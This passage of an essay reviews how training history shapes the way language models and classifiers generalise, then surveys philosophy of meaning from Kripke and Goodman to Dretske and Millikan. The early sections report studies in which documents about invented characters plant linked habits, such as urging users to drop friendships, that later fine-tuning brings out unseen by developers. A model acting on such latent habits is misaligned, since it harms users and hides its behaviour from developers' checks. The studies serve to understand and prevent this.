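The method also reduces a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this relationship, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. Adding an instruction to each training prompt to expect higher ratings for ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. An instruction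 about an irrelevant property, such as shoe size, worked much less well. These results are averaged over at least ten seeds, so they are more reliable than most of the midtraining results.

By the same logic, a developer whose harmful examples nearly all contain violent words could tell the model during training to treat violent words as a sign of harm, then drop that instruction once the model is in use. The developer would first have to notice the shortcut because the method, as Wichers and colleagues acknowledge, requires knowing the unwanted behaviour in advance.

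Inoculation prompting changes the data, even though the answers stay the same, because the instruction is part of the input. One experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closer to testing preparation. They first taught a smaller model to associate "You are Bob" with Spanish and "You are Alice" with capitals. They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers, each preceded by "You are Bob". The model learned the capitals much more than the Spanish, about as selectively as with an explicit instruction about Spanish. Without the first stage, "You are Bob" did not have this effect. What the model had learned before thus changed how it generalised from the same second-stage examples, instruction included. The effect was weaker in the corresponding experiment with Alice, for unknown reasons.

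Inoculation can also fail or have side effects:

- Small changes of wording matter. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond".
- The unwanted habit can remain available. Tan and colleagues could still bring it out with some later instructions, and in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave on request.
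- The model may ignore the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often failed to produce the unwanted trait beforehand, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. Instructions that produce the trait more strongly tend to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues tested.
- The instruction can affect other habits. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also made the model learn capitals less well.

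*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to limit such side effects by adding the instruction only to examples that mix wanted and unwanted traits. Clean examples get neutral or unrelated prompts, or a prompt that tells the model not to follow the instruction.

### When the same data should arrive

A developer with a limited amount of specialised data can save it all for fine-tuning or mix some of it into pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) compared these options using models with 135 million weights. The models were trained on general web text, then on text about music, and finally on text about chemistry. The chemistry training made them forget some of what they had learned about music. Every model was trained on each piece of music text exactly once, and only the share included in pretraining varied.

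Saving all the music text for the second stage gave the best performance on music immediately afterwards. After the chemistry training, however, models performed better on music if their pretraining had included some of the music text, and dividing that text between the two stages worked best. The amount of each kind of text was the same for every model, so the differences came from when the text was used.

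In another series, Feng and colleagues continued the second stage until the models stopped improving. The models then performed almost equally well on music regardless of how much of it they had seen during pretraining, but those that had seen more forgot less during the chemistry training. As with the refusal branches, comparing the models before the last stage would not have shown this difference.

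To explain this, Feng and colleagues analyse a linear network with two layers, in which the strength of a feature is roughly the product of two weights, u and v. If the target strength is 1, the loss for that feature is (uv − 1)², and its slopes are

2(uv − 1)v with respect to u, and 2(uv − 1)u with respect to v.

When both of a feature's weights are 0, both slopes are 0, so training never develops the feature. Pretraining on web text alone leaves the features that only music needs near zero. The second stage then has to fit the music by altering features that other subjects share, and the later chemistry training overwrites those changes. Including a little music in pretraining develops the music-only features, which the chemistry data do not affect. The proof covers only this simplified network, and the experiments measured loss on text, not how a classifier sorts novel inputs.

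In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in larger models. They pretrained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5 per cent drawn from a specialist collection of 300 million tokens. They then fine-tuned every model on the collection until it stopped improving. Including the collection in pretraining lowered the final loss by 2.0 per cent for music notation, 1.5 per cent for mathematical proofs and 0.8 per cent for chemistry. For music, models pretrained without it needed 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same loss.

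This comparison isolates timing less well, because the models with early exposure saw the music collection many more times. But extra repetition during fine-tuning did not substitute for early exposure. A model that had seen the collection 33 times during pretraining overfitted less in fine-tuning than one seeing it for the first time. Baek and colleagues suggest that the surrounding general text keeps the model from memorising the collection.

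They advise developers to include specialist data as early as possible, but they found an exception. When they had only 30 million tokens of it and a long pretraining run, adding it during the last 20 billion tokens worked better than including it from the start, because starting early repeated the data too often. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also reports that a trained behaviour survived better after midtraining than after alignment fine-tuning alone. The best time to add specialist data therefore seems to depend on how much of it there is and what training follows.

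Researchers studying animals raised the question of timing much earlier. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at one colour, but not at a similar one, often pecks most at a third colour, further from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. The shift tends to disappear with errorless learning, a procedure in which the experimenter introduces the unrewarded colour so gradually that the bird hardly ever pecks at it. In *How training and testing histories affect generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2007) showed that a simple neural network could reproduce the effect of errorless learning. In a later version of this work, a 2011 book chapter, they call the general issue path dependence.

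The network also reproduced two effects of testing. Tests without food can alter peak shift, and an animal's strongest response can move toward the middle of the range of test stimuli. Animals learn during tests as well as during training. A classifier with fixed weights does not, but it can change in a similar way if its developer trains it further on the test inputs.

### What the developer can foresee

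These experiments show that developers can steer how a model generalises. This doesn't mean they can predict what it will do with every novel input. Baines and colleagues knew which two rules were competing, chose documents that favoured one of them and tested the model on cases where the two conflicted. Success on such a test shows control over the choice between those two rules, but not over properties that nobody thought to vary.

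Documents can also create new tendencies that fine-tuning later brings out. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explained science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discouraged people from keeping their friends. The researchers then fine-tuned the models only on science explanations in the rubber-duck style. The models also began urging users to let their friendships fade.

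The second habit appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of replies across three characters and both models. It appeared in no replies after the documents alone or after the same fine-tuning without the documents. A developer who tested the model before fine-tuning, or inspected only the fine-tuning examples, would have had no warning.

The trigger was fairly specific. In one of the two models, fine-tuning on the habit from the documents brought out the second habit in 49 to 93 per cent of replies, but fine-tuning on a similar alternative, such as a different scientific interest, did so in at most 10 per cent. The links could also form chains. The researchers added documents about another character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64 per cent of replies to questions designed to reveal that habit, although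 no document mentioned both the style and whisky.

The evidence is limited because the documents stated the links unusually plainly, and the reported margins of error cover variation between replies but not between training runs. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens with the much more varied text used in real pretraining. They could prevent the second habit by training the model against it before fine-tuning, but only because they already knew what it was.

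A check that takes less compute is to instruct the model, before any fine-tuning, to show the intended habit. In a model trained on the documents, this instruction alone brought out the second habit in 45 to 56 per cent of replies, compared with none in a model that had not been trained on them. But the researchers had written their test questions to reveal that habit. A developer who checked only Ducky's science explanations might miss it because they never thought to ask about friendship.

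## Words applied to cases nobody foresaw

People also learn categories from a limited number of examples and later meet things unlike any of them. Philosophers have long asked whether a word's earlier use already determines how it applies to these new things. In "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), Mark Wilson imagined an isolated island people, the Druids, who have never seen an aeroplane. They call it a bird if they first see one in the air, but a house if they first find one on the ground. Either way, they believe they are using the old word with its old meaning. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, a manuscript about such cases, adds that an islander who took a crashed plane for a house might discover that it isn't made of wood and give up his belief that all houses are wooden.

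*We Live Forwards But Understand Backwards* (Jackman, 1999) adapts the story so that its two histories differ only in the order of events. Its islanders have a word, "ave". All the birds on their island fly and nothing else there does, so nothing in their use of the word shows whether it means "bird" or "flying thing". One islander, Edwin, believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. If he first sees a plane in the sky, the first belief leads him to call it an ave, and he drops the second belief when the plane lands and proves lifeless. If he first sees it on the ground, the second belief leads him to say that it isn't an ave, and he drops the first when it takes off.

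In both histories, Edwin ends up knowing that planes fly and that they are not alive. The histories differ only in the order in which he learned these facts, yet planes are aves in only one history.

Jackman also gives a less fanciful example. Around 1820 naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a type of zebra in Kenya. They later named a different-looking type in what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra", and then found that the two types interbred and blended into each other near the Zambezi river. Both turned out to be races of a single species. This can't be tested, but Jackman thinks that if the naturalists had explored the Zambezi before the interior of Zimbabwe, they would probably have concluded that Grant's zebra lived across most of East Africa, and the name would have come to cover the whole species.

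### Whether the word already had an extension

A word's extension is the set of all things to which it correctly applies, including things nobody has yet encountered. According to Jackman, Wilson required any claim about a word's extension to rest on behaviour that one could reasonably extrapolate from the community's practice at the time. The islanders' practice before the plane fits "bird" and "flying thing" equally well as meanings of "ave", so by this standard it had not yet settled whether "ave" applied to planes. Wilson held that similar cases arise almost whenever science enlarges people's view of the world.

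What the islanders said can still be meaningful even if a word's extension was unsettled. Jackman reports that Wilson suggested treating their early use as something like partial reference, an idea from the philosopher Hartry Field. "Ave" then partially refers to birds and partially to flying things. A sentence is true if true on both readings, false if false on both, and otherwise neither.

| Sentence | "Ave" means bird | "Ave" means flying thing | Verdict |
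|---|---|---|---|
| Some aves are tasty | true | true | true |
| Aves are found only on this island | false | false | false |
| All aves lay eggs | true | false | neither |

Jackman prefers temporal externalism, the view that later use helps determine what a word meant all along. He starts from an idea many philosophers accept, that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. For example, a person today can refer to Thales because a chain of earlier speakers leads back to him. Jackman argues that if a speaker's linguistic practice includes past use, it is arbitrary to exclude future use.

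For Jackman, only some later changes in use bear on what a word meant earlier. A community can resolve the conflicts in its use of a word in several ways, which he calls equilibria. An equilibrium is accessible if it keeps enough of the community's firmly held beliefs and applications of the word, and no rival keeps significantly more. "Bird" and "flying thing" were both accessible to the islanders. English speakers once used "girl" for children of either sex. Jackman treats the later restriction to female children as a change of meaning because it wasn't accessible from the earlier use.

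Although this seems to let the future alter the past, Jackman replies that it involves no backward causation, just as none is involved when a ticket bought on Monday turns out on Saturday to have been the winning one. He also distinguishes what a word means from whether its meaning is settled. A meaning is settled at a given time only if the word has the same extension in every way history could continue from then. If Edwin first meets a grounded plane in 1998, he already meant "bird" in 1987, but this was not yet settled.

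*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that Edwin could be right that he had always meant the same thing only if he already had a standing belief about aves that allowed for planes. Speakers who knew no chemistry could intend "water" to cover whatever substance was in their lakes, since that substance was there all along, but Edwin had nothing comparable. Jackman can answer that the shared practice provides the continuity without any such belief. A simpler problem is that Edwin would feel sure he had always meant "bird" in one history and equally sure he had always meant "flying thing" in the other, so his confidence is not evidence for either.

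Jackman concedes that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer his account to partial reference. The choice matters little for path dependence, because on both accounts the order of events, rather than the islanders' use of the word before the plane arrived, determined how they later applied it.

### Different routes to the same case

Wilson returned to the subject in *Wandering Significance* (2006). Brandom's *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages* (2007) explains one of the book's examples, the word "hard". People test a material's hardness by squeezing, scratching, cutting or striking it, and these tests do not always give the same result. Squeezing suits rubber and plastics, scratching suits ceramics, and both are reasonable for some materials in between. Someone who comes to one of these materials by extending the methods used for brittle things may judge it harder than someone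 who starts from soft things. Brandom calls this path dependence and concludes that there may be no plain fact about which of two samples is harder.

Mathematics has an exact version of this. Every number except zero has two square roots, so a rule for "the" square root has to choose between them. Suppose we start with the number 1 and choose 1 as its root. We then move the number in a circle around zero in the complex plane, adjusting the root smoothly as we go. The root turns through half the angle that the number does, so when the number has gone full circle and returned to 1, the root has turned only 180 degrees and is now −1. There was only one smooth way to continue at each step, but the final root still depends on the route.

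### Kripke's quus

The islanders' two readings were both natural. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that a similar gap exists even where only one continuation seems possible. He took the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules, presenting it as the problem that had struck him in reading them rather than as his own view. His example is a function called quus, written here as ⊕:

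x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) set out the argument as follows.

1. Everyone has added only a finite number of pairs. Suppose that a speaker has never added a number as large as 57.
2. She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" she had always meant quus. To go on using the sign as before, she should answer 5.
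3. The suggestion is absurd, but if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. Her past answers do not, because they fit both functions.
4. The fact must do two things. It must make it the case that she meant addition, and it must show why 125 is the answer she ought to give.
5. The sceptic examines every candidate and finds that none does both. There was therefore no fact about what she meant.
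6. The same reasoning applies to what she means now, and to every other word.

The sceptic grants the speaker a perfect memory and full knowledge of her own mind and behaviour. On the usual reading, the problem is therefore that there is no fact about what she meant, rather than that she can't discover it. Hannah Ginsborg disputes this reading, holding that the argument begins from the speaker's inability to know that 125 continues her earlier use correctly.

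A general instruction does not settle what the speaker meant, because its words can be reinterpreted too. Perhaps she learned to add by counting out two heaps of objects, joining them and counting the result. She has counted only finitely many heaps, so Kripke's sceptic can propose that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the ordinary result unless one of the joined heaps had 57 or more items, in which case it gives 5. The sceptic can reinterpret the words of any further instruction that explains "count" in the same way.

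Addition is simpler than quus, but this does not answer the sceptic either. Simplicity may be a good reason to prefer one hypothesis about a fact to another, and the sceptic denies that there is a fact about which function the speaker meant. A mental picture or a characteristic feeling would need interpreting as much as the sign does. According to other theories, the missing fact lies in how the speaker learned the word.

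The argument extends beyond arithmetic. Kripke also invents the word "tabair", which covers tables everywhere except at the foot of the Eiffel Tower, where it covers chairs. If someone has never thought about tables at the Eiffel Tower, their past uses of "table" fit both meanings.

### The reply from dispositions

Many philosophers reply that the sceptic overlooks what the speaker would have done. People may never have asked her for 68 + 57, but she would have answered 125 if they had. On this view, called dispositionalism, her meaning addition by "+" consists in her dispositions to give such answers.

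The first of Kripke's three objections concerns error. A speaker who tends to forget to carry will answer 115 when asked for 68 + 57. If her dispositions determine what she means, she means some function other than addition for which 115 is right, and she has made no mistake. The theory was supposed to explain the difference between correct and mistaken use, but it counts every regular mistake as a correct use of a different rule.

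The second objection is that a speaker's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus to agree with addition wherever she has a disposition and to give 5 beyond that point. A dispositionalist may appeal to what she would answer with unlimited time and memory, but Kripke replies that nobody knows what a person with such a brain would do. If the dispositionalist stipulates that she would carry out her intention to add, the explanation is circular, because it presupposes that she means addition.

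The third objection is that a disposition is about what a speaker will do, while meaning is about what she should do. The strength of this objection depends on what "should" means. Almost everyone accepts that a word's meaning makes some uses of it correct and others incorrect. Critics such as Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi deny that it also obliges speakers to use the word correctly. If they are right, the third objection is much weaker, but the other two are unaffected.

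Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes a recent defence, also by Jackman. Jackman argues that Kripke attacked a version of the dispositional view that ties each word to its own dispositions. If meaning depends instead on the interpretation that best fits all of a speaker's dispositions together, a speaker can misapply a word. The speaker who answers 115 may also be disposed to count 125 objects when she joins the heaps, and to correct herself when someone points out the missing carry. The best overall interpretation is then that she means addition and adds badly.

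This answers the objection from error well, at least where the dispositions mostly agree, but Edwin's do not. Before any plane arrived, he was disposed to call one an ave if he first saw it flying and to refuse if he first saw it on the ground. An observer who knew all his dispositions could have predicted his usage in either history, but would not have found in them a single extension of "ave" that fit both.

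### Logical gaps and different histories

Quus and the aeroplane support two different claims. The first is that a word's past use never logically entails its next application. This holds for any word with a finite record of use, because someone can always define a second category that matches the record but differs on the next case. The second is that different histories would in fact lead people to apply the word differently. This is a claim about people, and it may be true of only some words.

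The first claim does not imply the second. The examples used to teach arithmetic don't rule out answering 5 to 68 + 57, but nobody who learns arithmetic in the ordinary way gives that answer, whatever order the examples came in. The second claim does not imply the first either. Even if the rule for addition settled every sum, pupils with different teachers might still answer 68 + 57 differently because one teacher had neglected carrying.

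The two claims also need different evidence. Kripke could establish the first, if it is true, by definition and argument. The second requires comparing histories, and philosophers have mostly had to imagine these or speculate about a single real one, as Jackman does with the zebras. With classifiers, researchers can compare real histories by repeating training runs.

### Goodman's grue

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) contains an older, similar puzzle. He defined "grue" as applying to things examined before a certain time t if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. If t is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two statements lead to conflicting predictions about whether an emerald first examined after t will be green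 or blue.

Goodman pointed out that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a time, since that depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and to that person "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time.

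Goodman's puzzle is about prediction. He assumes that "green" and "grue" have definite meanings, and asks which of them we may extend to new cases given the evidence about emeralds. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that a speaker meant green rather than grue. Answering Goodman would not answer the sceptic, because even if the evidence supports "all emeralds are green", the speaker may have meant grue by "green".

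Goodman's solution relies on history. People have often used "green" in successful predictions, so it is better entrenched than "grue", and he held that the better entrenched predicate takes precedence when two conflict. This accounts for actual practice, but it also means that a community whose ancestors had predicted with "grue" would be equally entitled to expect blue emeralds after t. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that what the evidence supports could depend on linguistic habit.

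### Open texture and the vehicle in the park

Kripke's and Goodman's alternatives are deliberately strange, but Friedrich Waismann, in "Verifiability" (1945), described gaps that ordinary speakers would recognise. Suppose an animal looks and behaves like a cat but later grows gigantic, or comes back to life after dying. Waismann thought the existing use of "cat" does not determine whether to call it an extraordinary cat or a new species.

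He called this feature of words open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) report that a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which nothing determines whether the predicate applies. The object need not exist, so open texture differs from ordinary vagueness, as in "heap", where speakers hesitate over cases they meet every day. A chemist may have no doubts about any actual sample of gold, but could still face one that passed every test for gold and gave off an unknown kind of radiation. A stricter definition would cover that sample, but other unforeseen cases could still arise. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) argues that the incompleteness belongs to the concept itself and does not come only from the chance that something unforeseen will turn up.

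The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart borrowed the phrase to describe laws. His example, from 1958, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly excludes an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a surrounding penumbra, where a judge has to choose whether the rule applies.

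Hart gave two reasons for this in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are also incomplete. They wanted quiet in the park, but they never considered whether to give up some of it for children who enjoy electric toy cars. Once the case arises, somebody must weigh the two interests, and the decision makes both the rule's aim and the word's meaning more definite.

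Waismann's giant cat raises a question about description, and little may depend on the answer. But an official who calls something a vehicle under Hart's rule excludes it from the park, and calling an act harmful usually counts against it. Applying such words to a new case involves judging what the category is for, which a list of earlier examples may not show. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, warns against reading all of Waismann's argument into Hart. Waismann was attacking verificationism, the theory that a statement's meaning lies in how one would verify it, which was not Hart's concern.

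Lon Fuller objected in 1958 that even Hart's core cases depend on the rule's purpose. His example was a working army truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary standard, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to exclude it. If Fuller is right, there are fewer easy cases than Hart supposed, and a new purpose can cast doubt on a case that had looked clear.

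In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court considered whether a man who had moved a stolen plane between states had broken a law against transporting stolen motor vehicles. The law covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails. The Court decided that this did not include aircraft, because in everyday speech the word "vehicle" makes people picture something that moves on land. Later courts could cite the ruling when they faced other unfamiliar machines. Jackman compares the growth of word meaning to case law because each decision changes what the next one has to fit.

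### Answers to the sceptic

Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, accepts that no fact about the speaker makes it true that she means addition. He appeals instead to a community whose members check one another's answers. They are entitled to say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, and they withdraw the description if she begins to answer 5.

Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, objects that saying someone is "following a rule" then only expresses approval of her for conforming, and does not imply that a rule guides her. The proposal is also least helpful for a case that is new to everybody, because the community has no established answer to compare with hers. In Jackman's story, the islanders could all agree about the plane in either history.

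Pettit defends the idea that people really do follow rules. He argues that creatures who learn to respond to a pattern, act jointly and teach their young would come to treat disagreement about a case as a sign that at least one of them was not functioning properly. This would give them a standard beyond what each happens to do. But two groups of islanders who encountered the plane in different ways would disagree about it, and it is hard to see which group had malfunctioned.

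In *Scientific Knowledge* (1996), written with John Henry, the sociologists of science Barry Barnes and David Bloor defend meaning finitism, the view that nothing fixes in advance which things a word applies to. They accept this openness, which worries some philosophers. On this view, speakers have a finite number of accepted examples and judge whether a new thing is similar enough to them. Everything is similar to everything else in some respect, so past examples never compel the judgement, and people may later revise it. Each accepted application joins the examples used to judge the next, so successive applications are not independent.

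Finitism describes the zebras and the law of vehicles well, but it has trouble with mistakes that a whole community makes. If everyone once called a yellow mineral gold and chemists later showed it was iron pyrites, most people would say that the earlier speakers had been wrong. A finitist can say only that the community revised its judgement. Finitists can also move too quickly from the logical claim that earlier examples do not compel an answer to the historical claim that people with the same training will sometimes answer differently. Even if the logical claim is true, people with the same training may always give the same answer, as they do for 68 + 57.

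In "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984), John McDowell rejects the sceptic's assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. He argues that the paradox arises only on this assumption, because each interpretation then needs another. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. Someone brought up in the custom of adding simply understands "+", and the fact that she means addition need not be reduced to facts of another kind. According to Verheggen, most early commentators likewise thought that Wittgenstein meant to dissolve the paradox by exposing a mistaken assumption.

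McDowell avoids the regress of instructions, but he doesn't explain how a finite upbringing gives a person a grasp of infinitely many cases. Kripke had already considered whether meaning addition by "plus" is a basic mental state, and found such a state mysterious. McDowell would reply that it is a mistake to demand an explanation in other terms. That reply is more persuasive for addition than for "ave", because the islanders have the same upbringing in each history until the plane arrives, and in each they would think they were simply applying the word as it requires.

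In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, because things that share them really resemble one another. On his view, a word means whatever best combines naturalness with fit to speakers' use of it. Green things are more alike than grue things, and addition is more natural than quus, so "green" means green and "plus" means addition without speakers having to do anything to exclude grue and quus, which also fit past use.

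Critics doubt that the world contains such a ranking, or that it could determine what people mean without their knowledge. The theory also has an awkward consequence. If "bird" is a more natural category than "flying thing", the islanders who first saw the plane in the air and called it an ave were wrong, and would remain wrong even if every later speaker agreed with them. Jackman thinks ancient Mesopotamians referred to gold because later speakers developed the word in one of the directions its early use left open, rather than because gold is a specially eligible kind.

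James Shaw, as Verheggen summarises him, defends a more modest version of Lewis's idea. On this view, a speaker meant addition because addition is the most regular continuation, in the everyday sense of "regular", of the good answers that she and others have given. This doesn't require an objective ranking of properties. It rules out quus, whose answers suddenly drop to 5, but "bird" and "flying thing" seem about equally regular ways to continue the islanders' use of "ave".

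## Whether learning history fixes what a category means

In Jackman's story, whether the islanders called a plane an "ave" depended on how they first met one. History can affect what people say in this way, and the American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that it also determines what they ought to say. On his account, a learner acquires a concept during a limited period of instruction, and the concept goes on meaning whatever it came to indicate in that period. A later answer can then be mistaken, which Kripke's quus argument had seemed to rule out.

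### The learning period

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, builds the account on a definition of information. A signal carries the information that a thing s is F if

P(s is F, given the signal and what the receiver already knows) = 1,

and the receiver's earlier knowledge alone gives a probability below 1. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading makes this certain. Dretske rejects any lower threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that a fruit is ripe and 0.91 probable that it is sweet, and so carry both pieces of information, yet not carry the information that the fruit is ripe and sweet.

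Information in this sense is always true, whereas people often misapply concepts. Dretske explains the difference by comparing concepts to the symbols on a map. Blue ink means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, so a blue patch where there is no water still means water, and the map is wrong. Nobody assigns meanings to brain states, but Dretske thinks they get their meanings through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects the child's answers until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to birds. The structure then means "bird", because that is the information it developed to carry. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the child has mistakenly represented the plane as a bird.

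### Fodor's look-alike

Jerry Fodor objected in "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" (1984) that a learning period cannot exclude things from a category's meaning just because they happened not to turn up during it. Suppose a child's lessons include forty birds, ten cats and ten dogs, but no planes. The child comes to say "bird" at the sight of any winged shape in the sky. A plane would have set off the same mental structure if one had appeared, so even during the lessons that structure responded to birds or planes. If it carried the information "bird or plane" all along, the child who later says "bird" to a plane has applied the concept correctly and made no mistake.

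Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because any error seems to become a correct answer if the category is taken to mean "X or Y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone mistaking a fox for a dog in bad light, and reports that no solution has won general agreement.

Dretske could reply that planes were not a real possibility during the lessons. He already holds that we take some background conditions for granted when we say that something carries information. A voltmeter carries information about a voltage even though its spring could break, because we set the probability of a broken spring to zero. But he concedes that choosing these conditions has "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element". Somebody would have to rule out planes but not the many species of bird that the child never saw.

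He could also reply that the teacher would have corrected the child. That is true, but the correction would have produced a different structure. Likewise, adding the frozen program to the two-feature model's training data produced a new classifier, whose behaviour does not show what category the earlier ones had learned. The reply also relies on the teacher's concept, so it could not explain how anyone first acquired a concept without a teacher.

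Another of Dretske's examples makes the difficulty worse. Everything a child learns to call "water" contains oxygen, so why doesn't the child's concept mean "thing with oxygen in it"? Dretske answers that we can test the child on air or rust, which contain oxygen but are not water. If the child doesn't call them water, the child has not become sensitive to oxygen. This treats the child's answer to a novel sample as evidence about which concept the child has. By the same reasoning, a child who calls a plane a bird has become sensitive to winged shapes and has a concept that covers planes. Dretske instead treats that answer as a mistake in using the concept, and gives no clear rule for telling the two cases apart. *Naturalizing Semantics* also concludes that his appeal to learning does not make room for misrepresentation.

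Fodor's own solution, from 1987, does not rely on history. On his theory of asymmetric dependence, planes trigger "bird" by mistake if they do so only because birds do. If birds stopped triggering it, planes would stop too, but if planes stopped, birds would still trigger it. *Naturalizing Semantics* finds that this theory also has trouble with error.

### Functions from learning and from selection

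In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske put more weight on why a structure acquired its role. Suppose a state of the child's brain occurs when birds are present, and the teacher praises the child for saying "bird" at those moments. The praise connects the state to the word. The state now causes the word because it indicated birds, and it thereby acquires the function of indicating them. This account improves on the earlier one because planes play no part in explaining the connection. A plane would also have triggered the state, but none appeared while the child was being praised.

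However, the category the child learned could still include planes if it is "winged thing" rather than "bird". Every bird in the lessons was also a winged thing, so the teacher praised the child for responding to winged things as often as for responding to birds. Both descriptions explain the connection equally well. PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* identifies this as the main objection to theories that derive meaning from function: the functions seem too indeterminate to give a state one definite content.

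Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) presents a teleological theory of content, which appeals to a longer history than an individual's learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says that such theories usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so the function of a heart is to pump blood.

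According to Millikan, a representation means whatever had to be true for the mechanism that uses it to succeed. A frog's eye sends a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the frog's tongue shoots out. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so the signal means food. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made an error, even if every frog would do the same. Look-alikes such as the pellet don't change what the signal means, because its meaning depends on what made past uses succeed, not on what would set it off. Critics reply that the eye only ever detected small, dark, moving things and that selection favoured it for doing so, in which case the frog is right about the pellet.

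### Swampman

If meaning depends on history, two systems that behave identically can still differ in meaning. The best-known example is in Donald Davidson's "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning destroys Davidson as he stands near a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, which he called Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that its words have no meaning, because it never learned them.

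Davidson accepted this conclusion, but many philosophers find it absurd. Artiga (2012) discusses the case as an objection to historical theories such as those Millikan and David Papineau published in 1984. He also describes Jesse Prinz's attempt to avoid the problem. For Prinz, John's concept means "dog" partly because dogs cause it in all the nearby possible worlds where John has it. This condition concerns what would happen rather than what did happen, so a duplicate of John can meet it too.

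A classifier with randomly drawn weights can come close to being a Swampman. Suppose an engineer draws weights for the two-feature model at random and gets (0.5, 0.5), the same weights that training produces from a start of (0, 0). The random and trained classifiers then score every input identically. On either of Dretske's accounts, the trained one has a category and the random one has none, because it never learned anything. On Millikan's account, the random classifier has no function of its own until somebody keeps it because it works. By Fodor's test, the two have the same category, since the same changes to their weights would have the same effects.

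The guessing experiments that tested the volume hypothesis are a real version of this, except that the experimenters kept only the networks that fit the training data. Keeping a network because it succeeded is a kind of selection, so a follower of Millikan could say that the surviving network has a function. Dretske, however, required learning in the individual.

It is much easier to accept that a random network has no category than that Swampman has no thoughts. The drawback is that no test of a network could show whether it has a category. A developer who received a file of weights without documentation could find out which posts it would flag but, on a historical theory, could not find out what it was classifying them as.

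### Whether two networks can share a concept

Two training runs always differ somewhere, so a strict historical theory might imply that no two networks share a concept. Paul Churchland argued that networks need only have similar concepts. When a network receives an input, each of its units has some level of activity. The list of these levels is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and Churchland identified concepts with positions in that space. Two concepts are then similar in meaning if they lie close together.

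Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, sum up several years of argument against this proposal. They object that closeness means nothing until we know what the dimensions stand for. On a map of faces, a dimension for nose width helps to predict which faces look alike, but one for the owner's weight does not. If causal links to the world give the dimensions their meaning, those links could give "dog" its meaning directly, and the space is unnecessary.

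Their main objection is that people with different pasts can have different spaces, and Churchland's proposal does not define how close two points are when they lie in different spaces. Suppose you think of Nebraska as about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space then has a dimension that mine lacks.

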